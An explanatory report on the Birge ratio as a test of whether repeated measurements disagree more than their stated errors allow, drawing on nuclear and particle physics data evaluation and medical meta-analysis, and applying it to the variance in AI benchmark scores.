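# The Birge ratio as a test for unmodelled variance in AI benchmark results

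## Stated errors, scatter and what a benchmark score measures

The Birge ratio tests whether several measurements of one quantity agree as closely as their published errors imply. It compares the scatter among the results with the scatter those errors predict, so it is close to one when the two match. A ratio well above one means the results lie much further apart than predicted, and the published errors are probably too small. The ratio comes from physics, where specialists still use it to decide how far to trust a set of published values. Scores on artificial intelligence (AI) benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, have the same outward form as these measurements. Each is a number with an error bar, often available from more than one source.

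Some published values for the half-life of caesium-137, a product of nuclear fission, differ by more than their stated errors can plausibly explain. Singh and Birch list three dozen values going back to 1951 in their training slides, *Averaging Methods for Experimental Measurements*. Measurements from 1980, 1983 and 1989 gave 11,009 ± 11, 10,921 ± 19 and 10,941 ± 7 days. The last two agree well, but the 1980 value is 68 days above the 1989 one. The two errors combined imply a typical difference of only about 13 days, and chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in a million pairs. Kacker, Forbes and colleagues (2008), in *Classical and Bayesian Interpretation of the Birge Test of Consistency*, call a set of results consistent if its dispersion is no more than one can reasonably attribute to the stated variances. These three results fail that test, but one cannot tell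 from the numbers alone which laboratory went wrong.

### Errors and averages

The figure after the ± sign is normally a standard uncertainty, which is an uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation. This definition comes from *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008) by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), the international body responsible for the vocabulary of measurement. If errors follow the bell-shaped normal curve, a result falls within one standard uncertainty of the true value about 68 per cent of the time and within two about 95 per cent of the time. Some laboratories publish a wider interval, the standard uncertainty multiplied by a "coverage factor" of two or three, and anyone comparing results must first divide by that factor. JCGM uses "error" for the unknown distance between a result and the true value, and "uncertainty" for the doubt about it, but physicists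 commonly use "error" for both. The *stated error* of a measurement is its published standard uncertainty.

Measurement errors have a random part and a systematic part. Random error comes from unpredictable changes in the measuring conditions, so it varies from one reading to the next. Systematic error shifts every reading in the same direction. In the caesium table, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's value for the half-life fell from 11,018.3 ± 9.5 days in 2002 to 10,900 ± 12 days in 2014. Singh and Birch attribute the revision to movement of the radioactive source's holder. The correction was about twelve times the error stated in 2002. Taking more readings with the same unnoticed fault would have made the 2002 value more precise but no more accurate.

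Averaging works on random error because high readings partly cancel low ones. If single readings have a standard deviation $s$, the standard error of the mean of $n$ independent readings is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The total of $n$ independent errors grows only as the square root of $n$, because positive and negative errors partly cancel, while averaging divides that total by $n$. Four readings with a standard deviation of 12 days therefore give a mean with a standard error of 6 days, and 144 readings give one of 1 day. The argument depends on independence, which means that the error in one reading gives no information about the error in another. A hundred readings from one badly calibrated instrument all contain the same calibration error, and so does their average.

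The same error can be systematic at one level and random at another. A calibration fault stays constant within a laboratory, so repeating the readings there never reveals it. Other laboratories have different faults, which appear as scatter when their results are compared. In *Unrecognized Sources of Uncertainties (USU) in Experimental Nuclear Data*, Capote, Badikov and colleagues (2019) make the point that nobody can identify a hidden systematic effect if all the data come from one experiment, however many data points it produced.

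### The people who compare published values

Data evaluators make such comparisons professionally. They compile every published measurement of a quantity, good and bad, with notes on how the experimenters obtained it, then derive one recommended value and error. One group has worked under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) since 1974. It has 16 data centres and more than 20 experts, who supply half-lives, energy levels and similar quantities for all isotopes, according to the IAEA's *International Network of Nuclear Structure and Decay Data Evaluators (NSDD)*. Other evaluators cover the fundamental constants (the CODATA task group) and the properties of particles (the Particle Data Group). The Birge ratio is a foundation of both these groups' statistical work, according to *A simple tool for weighted averaging of inconsistent data sets* (2024).

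An evaluator cannot repeat an experiment from 1963 and has only the published value, the published error and whatever description came with them. That record is often incomplete. *Templates of expected measurement uncertainties* (Neudecker, Lewis and colleagues, 2023) found that most data sets in EXFOR, the main database of nuclear reaction experiments, give no uncertainty for at least one source of error that would be expected from similar experiments. An evaluator who leaves the gap unfilled in effect sets that error to zero, which gives the measurement too much weight in the average.

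Evaluators can correct some of these problems by adjusting old values to current reference standards and estimating missing errors from comparable experiments. But Capote and colleagues describe cases in which evaluators accounted carefully for every known source of error and the results still scattered too widely. This report calls the variation they had not accounted for *unmodelled variance*. Its first sign is a plot in which the error bars of different experiments hardly overlap. Engineers use the recommended values and errors to judge the cost and safety of nuclear systems, and an error that is too small makes the data look more reliable than they are.

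The physicist Raymond T. Birge expressed this comparison as a ratio in *The Calculation of Errors by the Method of Least Squares* (1932). He treated the error calculated from the data's stated precision as a prediction and tested it against the error calculated from their scatter. He argued that if the ratio of the second to the first exceeds one by much more than chance would explain, systematic errors are almost certainly present.

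### How a benchmark yields a score

JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) explicitly includes measurements that are essentially computational, and a benchmark run is one of these. A benchmark is a set of *items*, each a question or a task. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Data* describes the outcome of any such test as a table with a row for each system, a column for each item and an entry for how that system did on that item. Many entries are simply right or wrong, and the score is then the average along a row. In the chapter's collection, MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, has 12,257 items, and CyBench, a set of computer-security challenges, has 40. A model that gets half its items right has a standard error of about 8 percentage points on 40 items and about half a point on 12,257, by the formula for the standard error of a mean.

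A benchmark runs each model through a *harness*, the software that sends each item to the model, gives it any tools it needs and scores the reply. The harness matters little for simple questions, but on tasks that take many steps, such as repairing a fault in a software project, it affects how the model searches, uses tools and recovers from mistakes. Scores on these tasks therefore measure the model and harness together.

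The harness puts the item into a *prompt format*, meaning its wording and layout. Studies surveyed in *Dating the Model* (2026) found that performance can shift substantially even between formats that have the same meaning and differ only in a separator or a space. The paper adds another source of variation, which a tester may never see. Some systems insert the current date into the hidden instructions before the question, so the same test run a month later has a slightly different input.

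The model then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each time assigning probabilities to the possible next tokens. The *sampling temperature* controls how it chooses among them. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, as *LLMbench* (2026) explains, and above zero it draws at random according to the probabilities. Even at temperature zero, repeated runs often give different answers, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware, the numerical precision and how many requests they process together. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that scores on its multi-step tasks varied at temperature zero under identical settings. For one pairing of model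 and harness, the variance was 1.2 per cent at temperature zero and 0.7 per cent at 0.6.

The *grader* comes last and decides whether the answer counts. It may compare the answer with a key, run tests on computer code or use a second language model as a judge. Two judges can mark the same answers differently. When a second AI judge re-marked some of the answers in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), it reproduced the gap between one pair of models almost exactly but reversed the order of another pair. The score also depends on the rule for combining answers. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), a small model gave 32 answers to each problem in a mathematics competition set. It scored 66.0 when averaged over single answers and 83.1 when only the most common answer to each problem counted.

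### Two kinds of random seed

A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator. It determines the sequence of "random" choices, so reusing a seed repeats the sequence and changing it produces a new one. Benchmark papers use the term for two separate things.

A *sampling seed* determines the random draws a trained model makes while it answers, so changing it produces new answers from the same model. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* measures the effect by regenerating answers under five seeds on a tenth of the benchmark. The standard deviation of the average score was between 0.012 and 0.044, depending on the model and the prompt. It would probably be smaller on the full benchmark, because independent variation in single answers averages out over more items.

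A *training seed* acts earlier, setting such things as the model's starting weights and the order of the training examples, so a new training seed produces a different model. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only this seed. On a fixed set of 1,000 items, the three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The paper gives the usual error from the choice of items as ±3.4 points, probably a 95 per cent interval, since the standard error for 1,000 right-or-wrong answers at this level would be only about 1.4 points. Three runs are too few to estimate the spread reliably, and two of the scores are almost equal; Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect an occasional training failure more than ordinary random variation. But several improvements they had earlier credited to better data were smaller than the gap between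 the lowest score and the other two.

Which seed matters depends on the claim. Someone who claims that one training method beats another needs to know how much results vary between training runs. A released model comes from a single training run, so a laboratory that tests it repeatedly will see variation from sampling but none from training.

### One quantity or several

To test whether repeated scores disagree, one must first define the quantity they measure. JCGM gives the example of a steel bar about a metre long. Measuring its length to the nearest micrometre requires specifying the temperature and pressure, because the bar expands and contracts, but neither matters to the nearest millimetre. Similarly, "the accuracy of this model on this benchmark" leaves the measurement conditions unspecified. If the phrase means accuracy under one exact prompt format with one grader, then a score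 obtained under another format measures a different quantity, and a difference between the two need not be an error. If it means accuracy under any reasonable format, the format is a source of error and belongs in the error bar.

Readers of leaderboards mostly take the second meaning, I think it is fair to say, while the published error bars fit the first.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that the intervals in common use leave out variation from the prompt, the grader and the temperature. Adding items does not shrink that variation, just as averaging more readings does not correct a badly calibrated instrument. A single run uses the same format and grader for every item, so any effect of those choices on the score is present throughout the run. Only a second run with different choices can reveal the effect as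 scatter.

Testing organisations and researchers now produce a number of such second runs. They therefore have several values for what looks like one quantity, each with a stated error, much as data evaluators have long had, and can ask whether the scatter between repeated scores shows that the published error bars are too small. JCGM says that when observed spread is compared with predicted spread, the prediction should include only those components of uncertainty that could have contributed to the spread. This condition is hard to meet with benchmarks, because the usual error bar describes the uncertainty from the choice of test items, and repeated runs generally use the same items.

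## Computing the Birge ratio and judging whether it is too large

The calculation needs only the published values and their stated errors. Take $N$ measurements $x_1, \dots, x_N$ of one quantity with stated errors $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_N$. Each measurement gets a weight equal to the inverse of its variance, and the weighted mean is

$$\bar{x} = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

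A result with half the error of another counts four times as much. Schmelling, in *Averaging Measurements with Hidden Correlations and Asymmetric Errors*, shows that these weights give the mean the smallest possible variance when the measurements are independent. The *internal error* of the mean then follows from the stated errors alone:

$$\sigma_{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i}}.$$

The values $x_i$ do not appear in this formula. Trassinelli and Maxton (2024), in *A minimalistic and general weighted averaging method for inconsistent data*, call this its drawback, since the error of the mean comes out the same however far apart the results lie. The scatter enters through chi-squared, the sum of the squared distances from the mean, each in units of its own stated error:

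$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(x_i - \bar{x})^2}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

Dividing chi-squared by its *degrees of freedom*, here $N-1$, and taking the square root gives the Birge ratio. Multiplying the internal error by the ratio gives the *external error*, which reflects the scatter:

$$R = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N-1}}, \qquad \sigma_{\text{ext}} = R\,\sigma_{\text{int}}.$$

### Two lifetimes for palladium-100

Singh and Birch give an example small enough to work by hand. Two groups used the same general technique to measure the mean lifetime of the first excited state of the palladium-100 nucleus. One obtained 9.0 ± 0.4 picoseconds and the other 13.3 ± 0.9.

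The weights are $1/0.4^2 = 6.25$ and $1/0.9^2 = 1.23$, which add up to 7.48. The weighted mean is $(6.25 \times 9.0 + 1.23 \times 13.3)/7.48 = 9.7$ picoseconds, and the internal error is $1/\sqrt{7.48} = 0.37$. The first result lies 1.77 stated errors below the mean and the second 3.99 above it, so

$$\chi^2 = 1.77^2 + 3.99^2 \approx 19.1, \qquad R = \sqrt{19.1/1} \approx 4.4.$$

The external error is $4.4 \times 0.37 = 1.6$ picoseconds. An evaluator who used it would report 9.7 ± 1.6 picoseconds, instead of the 9.7 ± 0.4 that the stated errors alone give. For two measurements, the formula simplifies to $\chi^2 = (x_1 - x_2)^2/(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)$, which again gives $4.3^2/0.97 = 19.1$.

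Most of this chi-squared comes from the 13.3 result, but that does not show that 13.3 is wrong. The mean always lies closer to the more precise measurement, so the less precise one contributes more to chi-squared whichever group made the mistake. Singh and Birch did not average the two results. They preferred the 9.0 because the group that found 13.3 had noted that its own statistics were poorer.

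### Why chi-squared averages N − 1

Suppose the true value is $\mu$. Expanding the squares gives an identity that holds for any set of measurements:

$$\sum_i \frac{(x_i - \mu)^2}{\sigma_i^2} = \chi^2 + \frac{(\bar{x} - \mu)^2}{\sigma_{\text{int}}^2}.$$

If the stated errors are right and no bias shifts the results, $(x_i - \mu)^2$ averages $\sigma_i^2$, so each term on the left averages one and the whole left side averages $N$. If the measurements are also independent, $\sigma_{\text{int}}^2$ is the true variance of the mean, so the last term averages one and chi-squared averages $N-1$. Chi-squared averages one less than $N$ because the mean is computed from the data and so lies closer to them than the true value does. The argument does not require the errors to be normally distributed.

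An analyst who fits several quantities at once loses one degree of freedom for each. In *Least-squares analysis of clock frequency comparison data*, Margolis and Gill (2015) fit $M$ frequency ratios between atomic clocks to $N$ measurements and divide chi-squared by $N-M$. When the true values come from outside the data, the analyst loses none. For example, in *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists*, Pernot (2022) checks the error bars on machine-learning predictions by dividing each prediction's error by its stated uncertainty and testing whether the results have a variance of one.

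Pernot also warns that a correct average can hide faults in parts of the data. The Birge ratio can hide them too. If half the laboratories overstate their errors and the other half understate them, $R$ can be close to one even though hardly any error bar is right.

### How far above one is too far

If every stated error is correct, chi-squared would average $N-1$ over many repetitions, but its value for any one set will usually be higher or lower. If the errors are also normally distributed, $R$ exceeds one for 32 per cent of pairs, 41 per cent of sets of five and 44 per cent of sets of ten. Trassinelli and Maxton simulated a set of values with correct errors and got a ratio of 1.1. When they added a random bias to each value, the ratio rose to 3.4.

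Some authors nevertheless treat one as the limit. *88Sr Reference Data* (Pucher, Kristensen and Kroeze, 2025), a compilation of the properties of strontium-88, prints the ratio beside a mean whenever it exceeds one, to indicate that the measurements are "statistically inconsistent". That rule would label roughly four in ten sound sets of five measurements as inconsistent. Margolis and Gill word the criterion better, looking for a ratio "significantly larger than one".

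How much larger depends on $N$. With normal errors, chi-squared per degree of freedom has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/(N-1)}$ around one, and some physicists use this as an acceptance band. *Pseudoscalar meson dominance, the pion-nucleon coupling constant and the Goldberger-Treiman discrepancy* (2025) applies it to ten measurements of the width of a short-lived particle. Chi-squared per degree of freedom was 2.44, about three standard deviations too high. Treating this as three standard deviations on a normal curve exaggerates the evidence that the measurements are inconsistent, because the chi-squared distribution has a long upper tail. Ten consistent measurements give a value this high about once in 110 sets, compared with about once in 740 for three standard deviations on a normal curve.

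Exact critical values avoid the problem. Singh and Birch recommend the 95 per cent level, which only one in twenty consistent sets exceeds. They tabulate chi-squared divided by $N-1$, which they call χ², so the square root of each entry is the limit for $R$. The table adds a row for 30 measurements, calculated in the same way.

| Measurements | χ²/(N−1), 95% | R, 95% | R, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.84 | 1.96 | 2.58 |
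| 3 | 3.00 | 1.73 | 2.15 |
| 5 | 2.37 | 1.54 | 1.82 |
| 10 | 1.88 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 30 | 1.47 | 1.21 | 1.31 |
| 100 | 1.24 | 1.12 | 1.17 |

The palladium pair, at 4.4, is far beyond either limit. The caesium-137 half-lives are too. Singh and Birch find a chi-squared per degree of freedom of 16.05 for them against a critical value of 1.54, which is an $R$ of 4.0 against 1.24. A ratio of 1.4 is harder to judge without knowing $N$, because it is unremarkable for five measurements, just over the limit for ten and very strong evidence of unmodelled variance for a hundred.

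Kacker and colleagues formally test the null hypothesis that the true variances are no larger than the stated ones. The p-value is the probability of a chi-squared at least as large as the observed one if the stated variances are exactly right. For the palladium pair it is about 1 in 80,000. They also prove that this p-value equals the Bayesian probability that the null hypothesis is true, given certain standard "non-informative" prior distributions. A p-value does not normally have that meaning, and an evaluator who knows that laboratories in a field tend to understate their errors has good reason to use a different prior.

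These critical values assume normal errors of known size. *Testing for Homogeneity in Meta-Analysis* (2009) notes that the statistician William Cochran saw the need for a correction as early as 1937, because in practice experimenters estimate their errors from limited data. If a laboratory estimates its error from five readings, the squared distance of its result from the true value, divided by the estimated variance, averages two instead of one. With three readings the average is infinite, because the three occasionally nearly coincide, which makes the estimated error close to zero. With 200 readings the average is only about 1 per cent too high. A high ratio among results whose error bars come from three or five repeated runs may therefore show only that the error bars are poorly estimated.

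### What a small set can miss

The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a fault of a given size. Suppose the true variance of every measurement is twice the stated one, so that the stated errors are too small by a factor of 1.41. Chi-squared is then on average twice as large as it would be if the stated variances were correct, and the power is the probability that an ordinary chi-squared variable exceeds half the critical value. At the 95 per cent level, the power is 31 per cent for five measurements, 49 per cent for ten and 85 per cent for thirty.

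With five measurements, the test misses a doubled variance about twice as often as it detects one. For an 80 per cent chance of detection, the true errors must be nearly eight times the stated ones with two measurements, 2.4 times with five, and 1.8 times with ten. A ratio below the critical value in a small set of measurements is therefore poor evidence that the error bars are right.

More measurements of the same quantity are often unavailable, but an evaluator may have many small sets for different quantities. Chi-squared values from independent sets can be added, as can their degrees of freedom:

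$$R_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_k \chi^2_k}{\sum_k (N_k - 1)}},$$

where $k$ runs over the sets. The quantities need not have anything in common, since every deviation is in units of its own stated error. Ten sets of five measurements have 40 degrees of freedom between them, and the chance of detecting a doubled variance rises from 31 to 93 per cent. Thirty pairs give 86 per cent, although one pair alone gives 17.

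Pooling, however, tests whether errors are too small across the whole collection. A high pooled ratio does not identify the sets responsible, and many sound sets can mask a serious fault in one.

### Ratios well below one

Results sometimes agree more closely than their errors imply. In small sets this may be chance. Five consistent measurements give an $R$ below 0.42 one time in twenty, and ten give an $R$ below 0.61 equally often. When chance is an unlikely explanation, the usual causes are overstated errors and positive correlation between the measurements. Overstated errors make the calculated uncertainty of the mean too large, whereas positive correlation makes it too small.

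Experimenters who are unsure about a systematic effect may add a generous allowance for it. Their results then scatter less than the stated errors imply, and the weighted mean is better than its internal error suggests. Positive correlation makes the mean worse, because an error that the measurements have in common stays in the mean without adding to the scatter. (Benchmark runs that reuse the same items produce low ratios for this reason.)

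The identity given earlier shows how much worse. If the stated errors are right but the measurements are correlated, the left side still averages $N$, while the last term averages the true variance of the mean divided by $\sigma_{\text{int}}^2$. Schmelling assumes that the observed chi-squared equals its average and solves for that variance:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{mean}} = (N - \chi^2)\,\sigma_{\text{int}}^2.$$

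For ten measurements with equal errors and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, chi-squared averages 4.5 instead of 9, so $R$ is typically about 0.7. The formula then gives a variance 5.5 times the internal one, which makes the error of the mean 2.3 times the value calculated from the stated errors alone. Schmelling offers the formula as a conservative choice when there is reason to suspect correlation. Chi-squared fluctuates so much in small sets that an analyst who applied the formula to every low value, and enlarged the errors for every high one, would systematically overstate errors.

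Particle physicists commonly read low ratios as a sign of correlation. *The 2009 World Average of α_s* (2009), which reviews measurements of the strong nuclear force's strength, calls a chi-squared below its degrees of freedom the usual sign of correlated errors. The review assumes a common degree of correlation and raises it until chi-squared reaches $N-1$. *The Nucleon Axial Form Factor from Averaging Lattice QCD Results* (2026) describes a similar procedure, also due to Schmelling, for combining results from large computer simulations whose correlations are unpublished.

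A low ratio can also mean that somebody made the results agree. An experimenter who gets a surprising value may search for mistakes until the value moves towards the accepted one, then stop. A reviewer may leave out results that do not fit. Either practice reduces the scatter without making the mean more accurate.

### The same statistic in medicine

Medical researchers run this test routinely under other names. A meta-analysis combines the results of several clinical trials, usually as a weighted mean with inverse-variance weights, and checks their agreement with a quantity called Cochran's $Q$. It is the same sum as chi-squared. *Quantifying heterogeneity in a meta-analysis* (2002) introduced $H$, the square root of $Q$ divided by its degrees of freedom, which is the Birge ratio. It also introduced $I^2$, now much the most popular of the three. *Measuring inconsistency in meta-analyses*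 describes $I^2$ as the percentage of the total variation across studies that is due to real differences and not to chance. With negative values set to zero, the formula is

$$I^2 = \frac{Q - (N-1)}{Q} = 1 - \frac{1}{R^2} \qquad (R > 1).$$

An $I^2$ of 50 per cent corresponds to an $R$ of 1.41, and 75 per cent to an $R$ of 2. The palladium pair has an $I^2$ of 95 per cent.

Higgins and López-López (2026), in *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis*, complain that readers often mistake $I^2$ for the size of the real differences between studies. It measures those differences relative to the stated errors, so it rises as the studies become more precise even if the real differences stay the same. They cite an overview of 134 meta-analyses of how common various conditions are, in which the median $I^2$ was 96.9 per cent, equivalent to an $R$ of about 5.7.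 Such studies can draw on huge surveys, whose errors are so small that even trivial differences produce a high $I^2$.

The Birge ratio of benchmark scores depends on the size of the stated errors as well as on the unmodelled variance. Suppose the unmodelled variance has a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the stated error is two points, $R$ will be about $\sqrt{1 + 1/4} = 1.1$. On a benchmark with 16 times as many items, the stated error falls to half a point and $R$ rises to about $\sqrt{1 + 4} = 2.2$. $R$ is higher in the second case because the error bars leave out a larger share of the total variance, not because the scores are less reliable.

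The test's low power has also long been known in medicine. According to *Evolution of Heterogeneity (I2) Estimates and Their 95% Confidence Intervals*, the median meta-analysis from Cochrane, a large producer of medical reviews, contains seven trials. With seven results, the test has a 39 per cent chance of detecting a doubled variance. Gavaghan, Moore and McQuay (2000) simulated trials of pain treatments and found that the common tests had extremely low power even when the real differences were very large. The tests also gave the wrong rate of false alarms when there were no differences. *Critical interpretation of Cochran's Q test depends on power and prior assumptions* examined 1,011 meta-analyses and concluded that a non-significant $Q$ usually left the probability of real differences about the same, whereas a significant one typically raised it considerably.

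### Physics and psychology compared

Because the ratio has no units, it can be compared across fields. In 1987 Hedges, in *How Hard Is Hard Science, How Soft Is Soft Science?*, used it to test the belief that physics experiments replicate much better than psychological ones. He compared 13 Particle Data Group reviews of particle masses and lifetimes, each covering at least ten measurements, with 13 reviews from psychology and education, on subjects such as sex differences in spatial ability and the effects of school desegregation. He defines Birge's ratio as $\chi^2/(N-1)$, without the square root.

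The ratio averaged 2.11 in physics and 2.09 in the social sciences. In each field, six of the 13 reviews showed statistically significant disagreement. Hedges did not claim that his reviews were representative, and the comparison is unfavourable to physics in one respect, because the full sets include results that the Particle Data Group had rejected as preliminary, poor in quality or lacking a stated error. But the group also rejected some results because they disagreed with the rest. Removing the rejected results, 34 per cent of the measurements, lowered the physics average to 1.43. For the mass of the charged pion, the group kept seven of ten measurements, and $R$ (with the square root) fell from 1.49 to 0.58. Hedges lowered the social-science average to 1.32 by deleting only 4 per cent of the studies, chosen for their effect on chi-squared.

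The equal averages mean that stated errors account for the scatter about equally well, or badly, in both fields. Psychologists' results can still be more spread out than physicists', because studies with a few dozen subjects have wide error bars and their results can vary a great deal without raising the ratio.

Hedges printed chi-squared for every review, so his physics data can also illustrate the effect of pooling. The 13 full sets have a total chi-squared of 331 on 168 degrees of freedom. This gives a pooled $R$ of 1.40, which would essentially never occur by chance. After the group's deletions, the total is 128 on 107 degrees of freedom, which gives an $R$ of 1.09 and a p-value of about 8 per cent.

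A pooled p-value is valid only if the analyst chose the sets without looking at their ratios. In the full data, the lifetimes of the charged kaon, the short-lived neutral kaon and the negative sigma particle each pass the test, with p-values of 13, 10 and 6 per cent, but they fail it when pooled, with a p-value of 1.6 per cent. This failure is weak evidence of a hidden fault, because these three have the highest ratios of the seven reviews that passed. Pooling all seven gives an $R$ of 1.02.

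## What data evaluators do when measurements disagree

An evaluator who finds a Birge ratio well above one still has to recommend a value and an error. Particle physicists mostly enlarge the error of the average using a fixed formula, though one group usually leaves the error unchanged and asks the experimenters what went wrong. Nuclear data evaluators use a similar formula when the disagreement is mild, and change the weights or remove measurements when it is serious.

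### The Particle Data Group's scale factor

The Particle Data Group publishes the standard tables of particle masses, lifetimes and decay rates. Under the rule in the Particle Data Group's *Review of Particle Physics* (2024), the group calculates the weighted mean, its internal error and chi-squared. The next step depends on chi-squared per degree of freedom:

- If it is at most 1, the group accepts the average and its internal error, unless it knows of a problem with the data.
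- If it is above 1, "but not greatly so", the group keeps the average and multiplies the internal error by a *scale factor*, $S = \sqrt{\chi^2/(N-1)}$.
- If it is very large, the group may publish no average at all. Alternatively, it publishes the average with an educated guess of the error, made deliberately cautious.

$S$ is another name for the Birge ratio. The rule has no critical value, so scaling begins as soon as the ratio exceeds one. The rule also doesn't specify how large a ratio counts as "very large". Pucher and colleagues use the same multiplication in their strontium tables.

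The group reasons that a large chi-squared probably means at least one experiment has understated its error. Since it does not know which, it assumes that all of them have done so by the same factor. Multiplying every stated error by $S$ divides chi-squared by $S^2$, which brings it down to exactly $N-1$. It also divides every weight by $S^2$, and this cancels in the average:

$$\frac{\sum_i (w_i/S^2)\,x_i}{\sum_i w_i/S^2} = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i} = \bar{x}.$$

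The central value therefore stays the same, and only its error grows. A reader who disagrees with the scaling can divide the published error by $S$ to recover the original error. But if one experiment is wrong, it keeps its full weight in the average.

If two results have equal errors, the scaled error is exactly half the gap between them, however small the original errors are, so the published interval just reaches both results. If the errors are unequal, the scaled error is less than half the gap. For example, the palladium-100 lifetimes are 4.3 picoseconds apart and have a scaled error of 1.6 picoseconds.

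The group changes the procedure slightly when the stated errors vary widely. It then calculates $S$ only from experiments whose stated error is below a cut-off,

$$\delta_0 = 3\sqrt{N}\,\sigma_{\text{int}}.$$

The factor of 3 is arbitrary, as the group says. Imprecise experiments hardly affect the average, but each counts as a full degree of freedom, and together they can hide a disagreement among the precise ones. The effect is easy to see in 19 half-lives of caesium-137 collected by MacMahon, Pearce and Harris (2003), in *Convergence of techniques for the evaluation of discrepant data*. Their internal error is 2.5 days, which puts the cut-off just under 33 days and excludes 11 of the 19. Those 11 carry only 1.5 per cent of the total weight. With all 19 included, $S$ is 4.3. The eight precise measurements alone give 5.6, and the scaled error rises from 11 to 14 days. (The group might well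 refuse to average data as discordant as these, so the figures illustrate only the arithmetic.)

The group's deletions can remove much of the excess scatter before anyone calculates $S$, as Hedges's figures showed. The group admits that its criterion for leaving out results that clearly conflict with more reliable ones is sometimes quite subjective. It defends its emphasis on selection by citing the physicist B. N. Taylor, who compared several algorithms for inconsistent data. Any such algorithm must handle both cases where the outliers are wrong and cases where the main body of results is wrong. Taylor found that the second kind was not infrequent, and concluded that the choice of data matters more than the choice of procedure.

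The group prints $S$ beside the average as a warning, so that readers can judge for themselves. If at least three experiments pass the cut-off and their chi-squared per degree of freedom exceeds 1.25, it also prints an *ideogram*, which is the sum of one bell-shaped curve per measurement. A small separate bump suggests a single stray result, while two large humps suggest that the experiments cluster around two different values. The group does not calculate any values from the ideogram.

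### Nuclear structure data

Evaluators of nuclear structure data publish the larger of the internal and external errors. The external error is larger exactly when $R$ exceeds one, so this gives the same result as the Particle Data Group's rule for mild disagreement. The two approaches differ when the ratio fails the test. Singh and Birch advise evaluators to try the weighted mean first and switch to another method if chi-squared reaches the critical value.

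They also advise against averaging when one measurement is clearly the best. For the half-life of thorium-222, they list nine papers and prefer a single result, 2.237 ± 0.013 milliseconds. That experiment followed the decay for 40 half-lives, and its paper was the only one of the nine to include a decay curve with good statistics.

For half-lives, *Guidelines for Nuclear Structure Evaluators* (Martin, 2022) also says that the recommended error should generally be no smaller than the smallest error among the measurements, and never below 0.01 per cent of the value. This is meant to stop averaging from shrinking systematic errors. If ten measurements with errors of 1 day each agree well, the larger of the internal and external errors is about 0.3 days, which the rule raises to 1 day.

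Some evaluators apply this minimum and others do not. Chen (2024), in *What should be Adopted for Uncertainty of Weighted Average?*, told a meeting of the international network that this makes the errors in the network's main database significantly inconsistent. Two entries based on equally good data can have errors that differ by a factor of three, and a user cannot tell from the number alone which rule the evaluator followed. Chen blames the network's policy document, which gives the formula for the average but no instructions for handling systematic errors.

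Chen says that the guidelines recommend the minimum explicitly only for half-lives, but Martin extends it to any quantity for which systematic errors dominate or their size is unknown. Chen also says that papers rarely state the statistical and systematic parts separately, so Martin's condition is often met. When papers do separate them, Martin advises averaging with the statistical errors alone and then adding the smallest systematic error in quadrature (as the square root of the sum of squares).

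Chen argues that averaging can never reduce a systematic error, and that the true error lies somewhere between the results of the two rules. I think the argument is too strong, because it holds only for an error common to all the experiments. If each laboratory has its own unrelated fault, the faults partly cancel in the average, and the minimum becomes more overcautious as measurements are added. Chen prefers the minimum as the safer choice, which is reasonable when nobody knows whether the faults are related.

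### Methods that change the weights

The Birge ratio treats all the stated errors alike. Nuclear data evaluators have developed several methods that do not.

One method limits any single measurement to 50 per cent of the total weight. If a measurement exceeds that limit, the evaluator enlarges its error until its share falls to 50 per cent. The evaluator then compares the weighted and unweighted means and adopts the unweighted one if their error bars do not overlap. Whichever mean is adopted, its error must be large enough to include the most precise measurement. MacMahon and colleagues trace the limit to a 1985 proposal by W. L. Zijp.

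Singh and Birch call the method arbitrary. With two measurements, it always gives equal weights. For palladium-100, it would move the average from 9.7 to 11.2 picoseconds, towards the result with the poorer statistics. The method can also enlarge errors when the measurements agree. In an example in Martin's guidelines, five measurements of the half-life of cobalt-62 have an $R$ of only 0.75. The most precise is 1.50 ± 0.04 minutes, and the evaluators raised its error fivefold to limit its weight. The recommended error is 0.10 minutes, whereas the stated errors alone would give 0.04. The evaluators had some reason for caution, because the paper with the most precise result did not show its decay curve.

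*Normalised residuals.* This method enlarges only the errors of measurements that lie too far from the mean. For each one, the evaluator calculates

$$r_i = \frac{x_i - \bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 - \sigma_{\text{int}}^2}}.$$

The denominator is the expected standard deviation of the measurement's distance from the mean. It is slightly less than $\sigma_i$ because each measurement pulls the mean towards itself. The limit for $|r_i|$ is $\sqrt{1.8 \ln N + 2.6}$, or 2.8 for 19 measurements. If any measurement exceeds the limit, the evaluator enlarges the error of the one with the largest $|r_i|$ until its $|r_i|$ equals the limit, then recalculates the mean and repeats until no measurement exceeds the limit.

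The *Rajeval technique*, published by Rajput and MacMahon in 1992, first rejects any measurement extremely far from the unweighted mean of the others. It then uses the same $r_i$ with a stricter limit, equivalent to about 2.05 for 18 measurements. The evaluator adds the internal error of the mean in quadrature to the stated error of each measurement beyond the limit, repeatedly if necessary. Singh and Birch recommend it only rarely, because it can enlarge an error by a factor of three or more, which is hard to justify.

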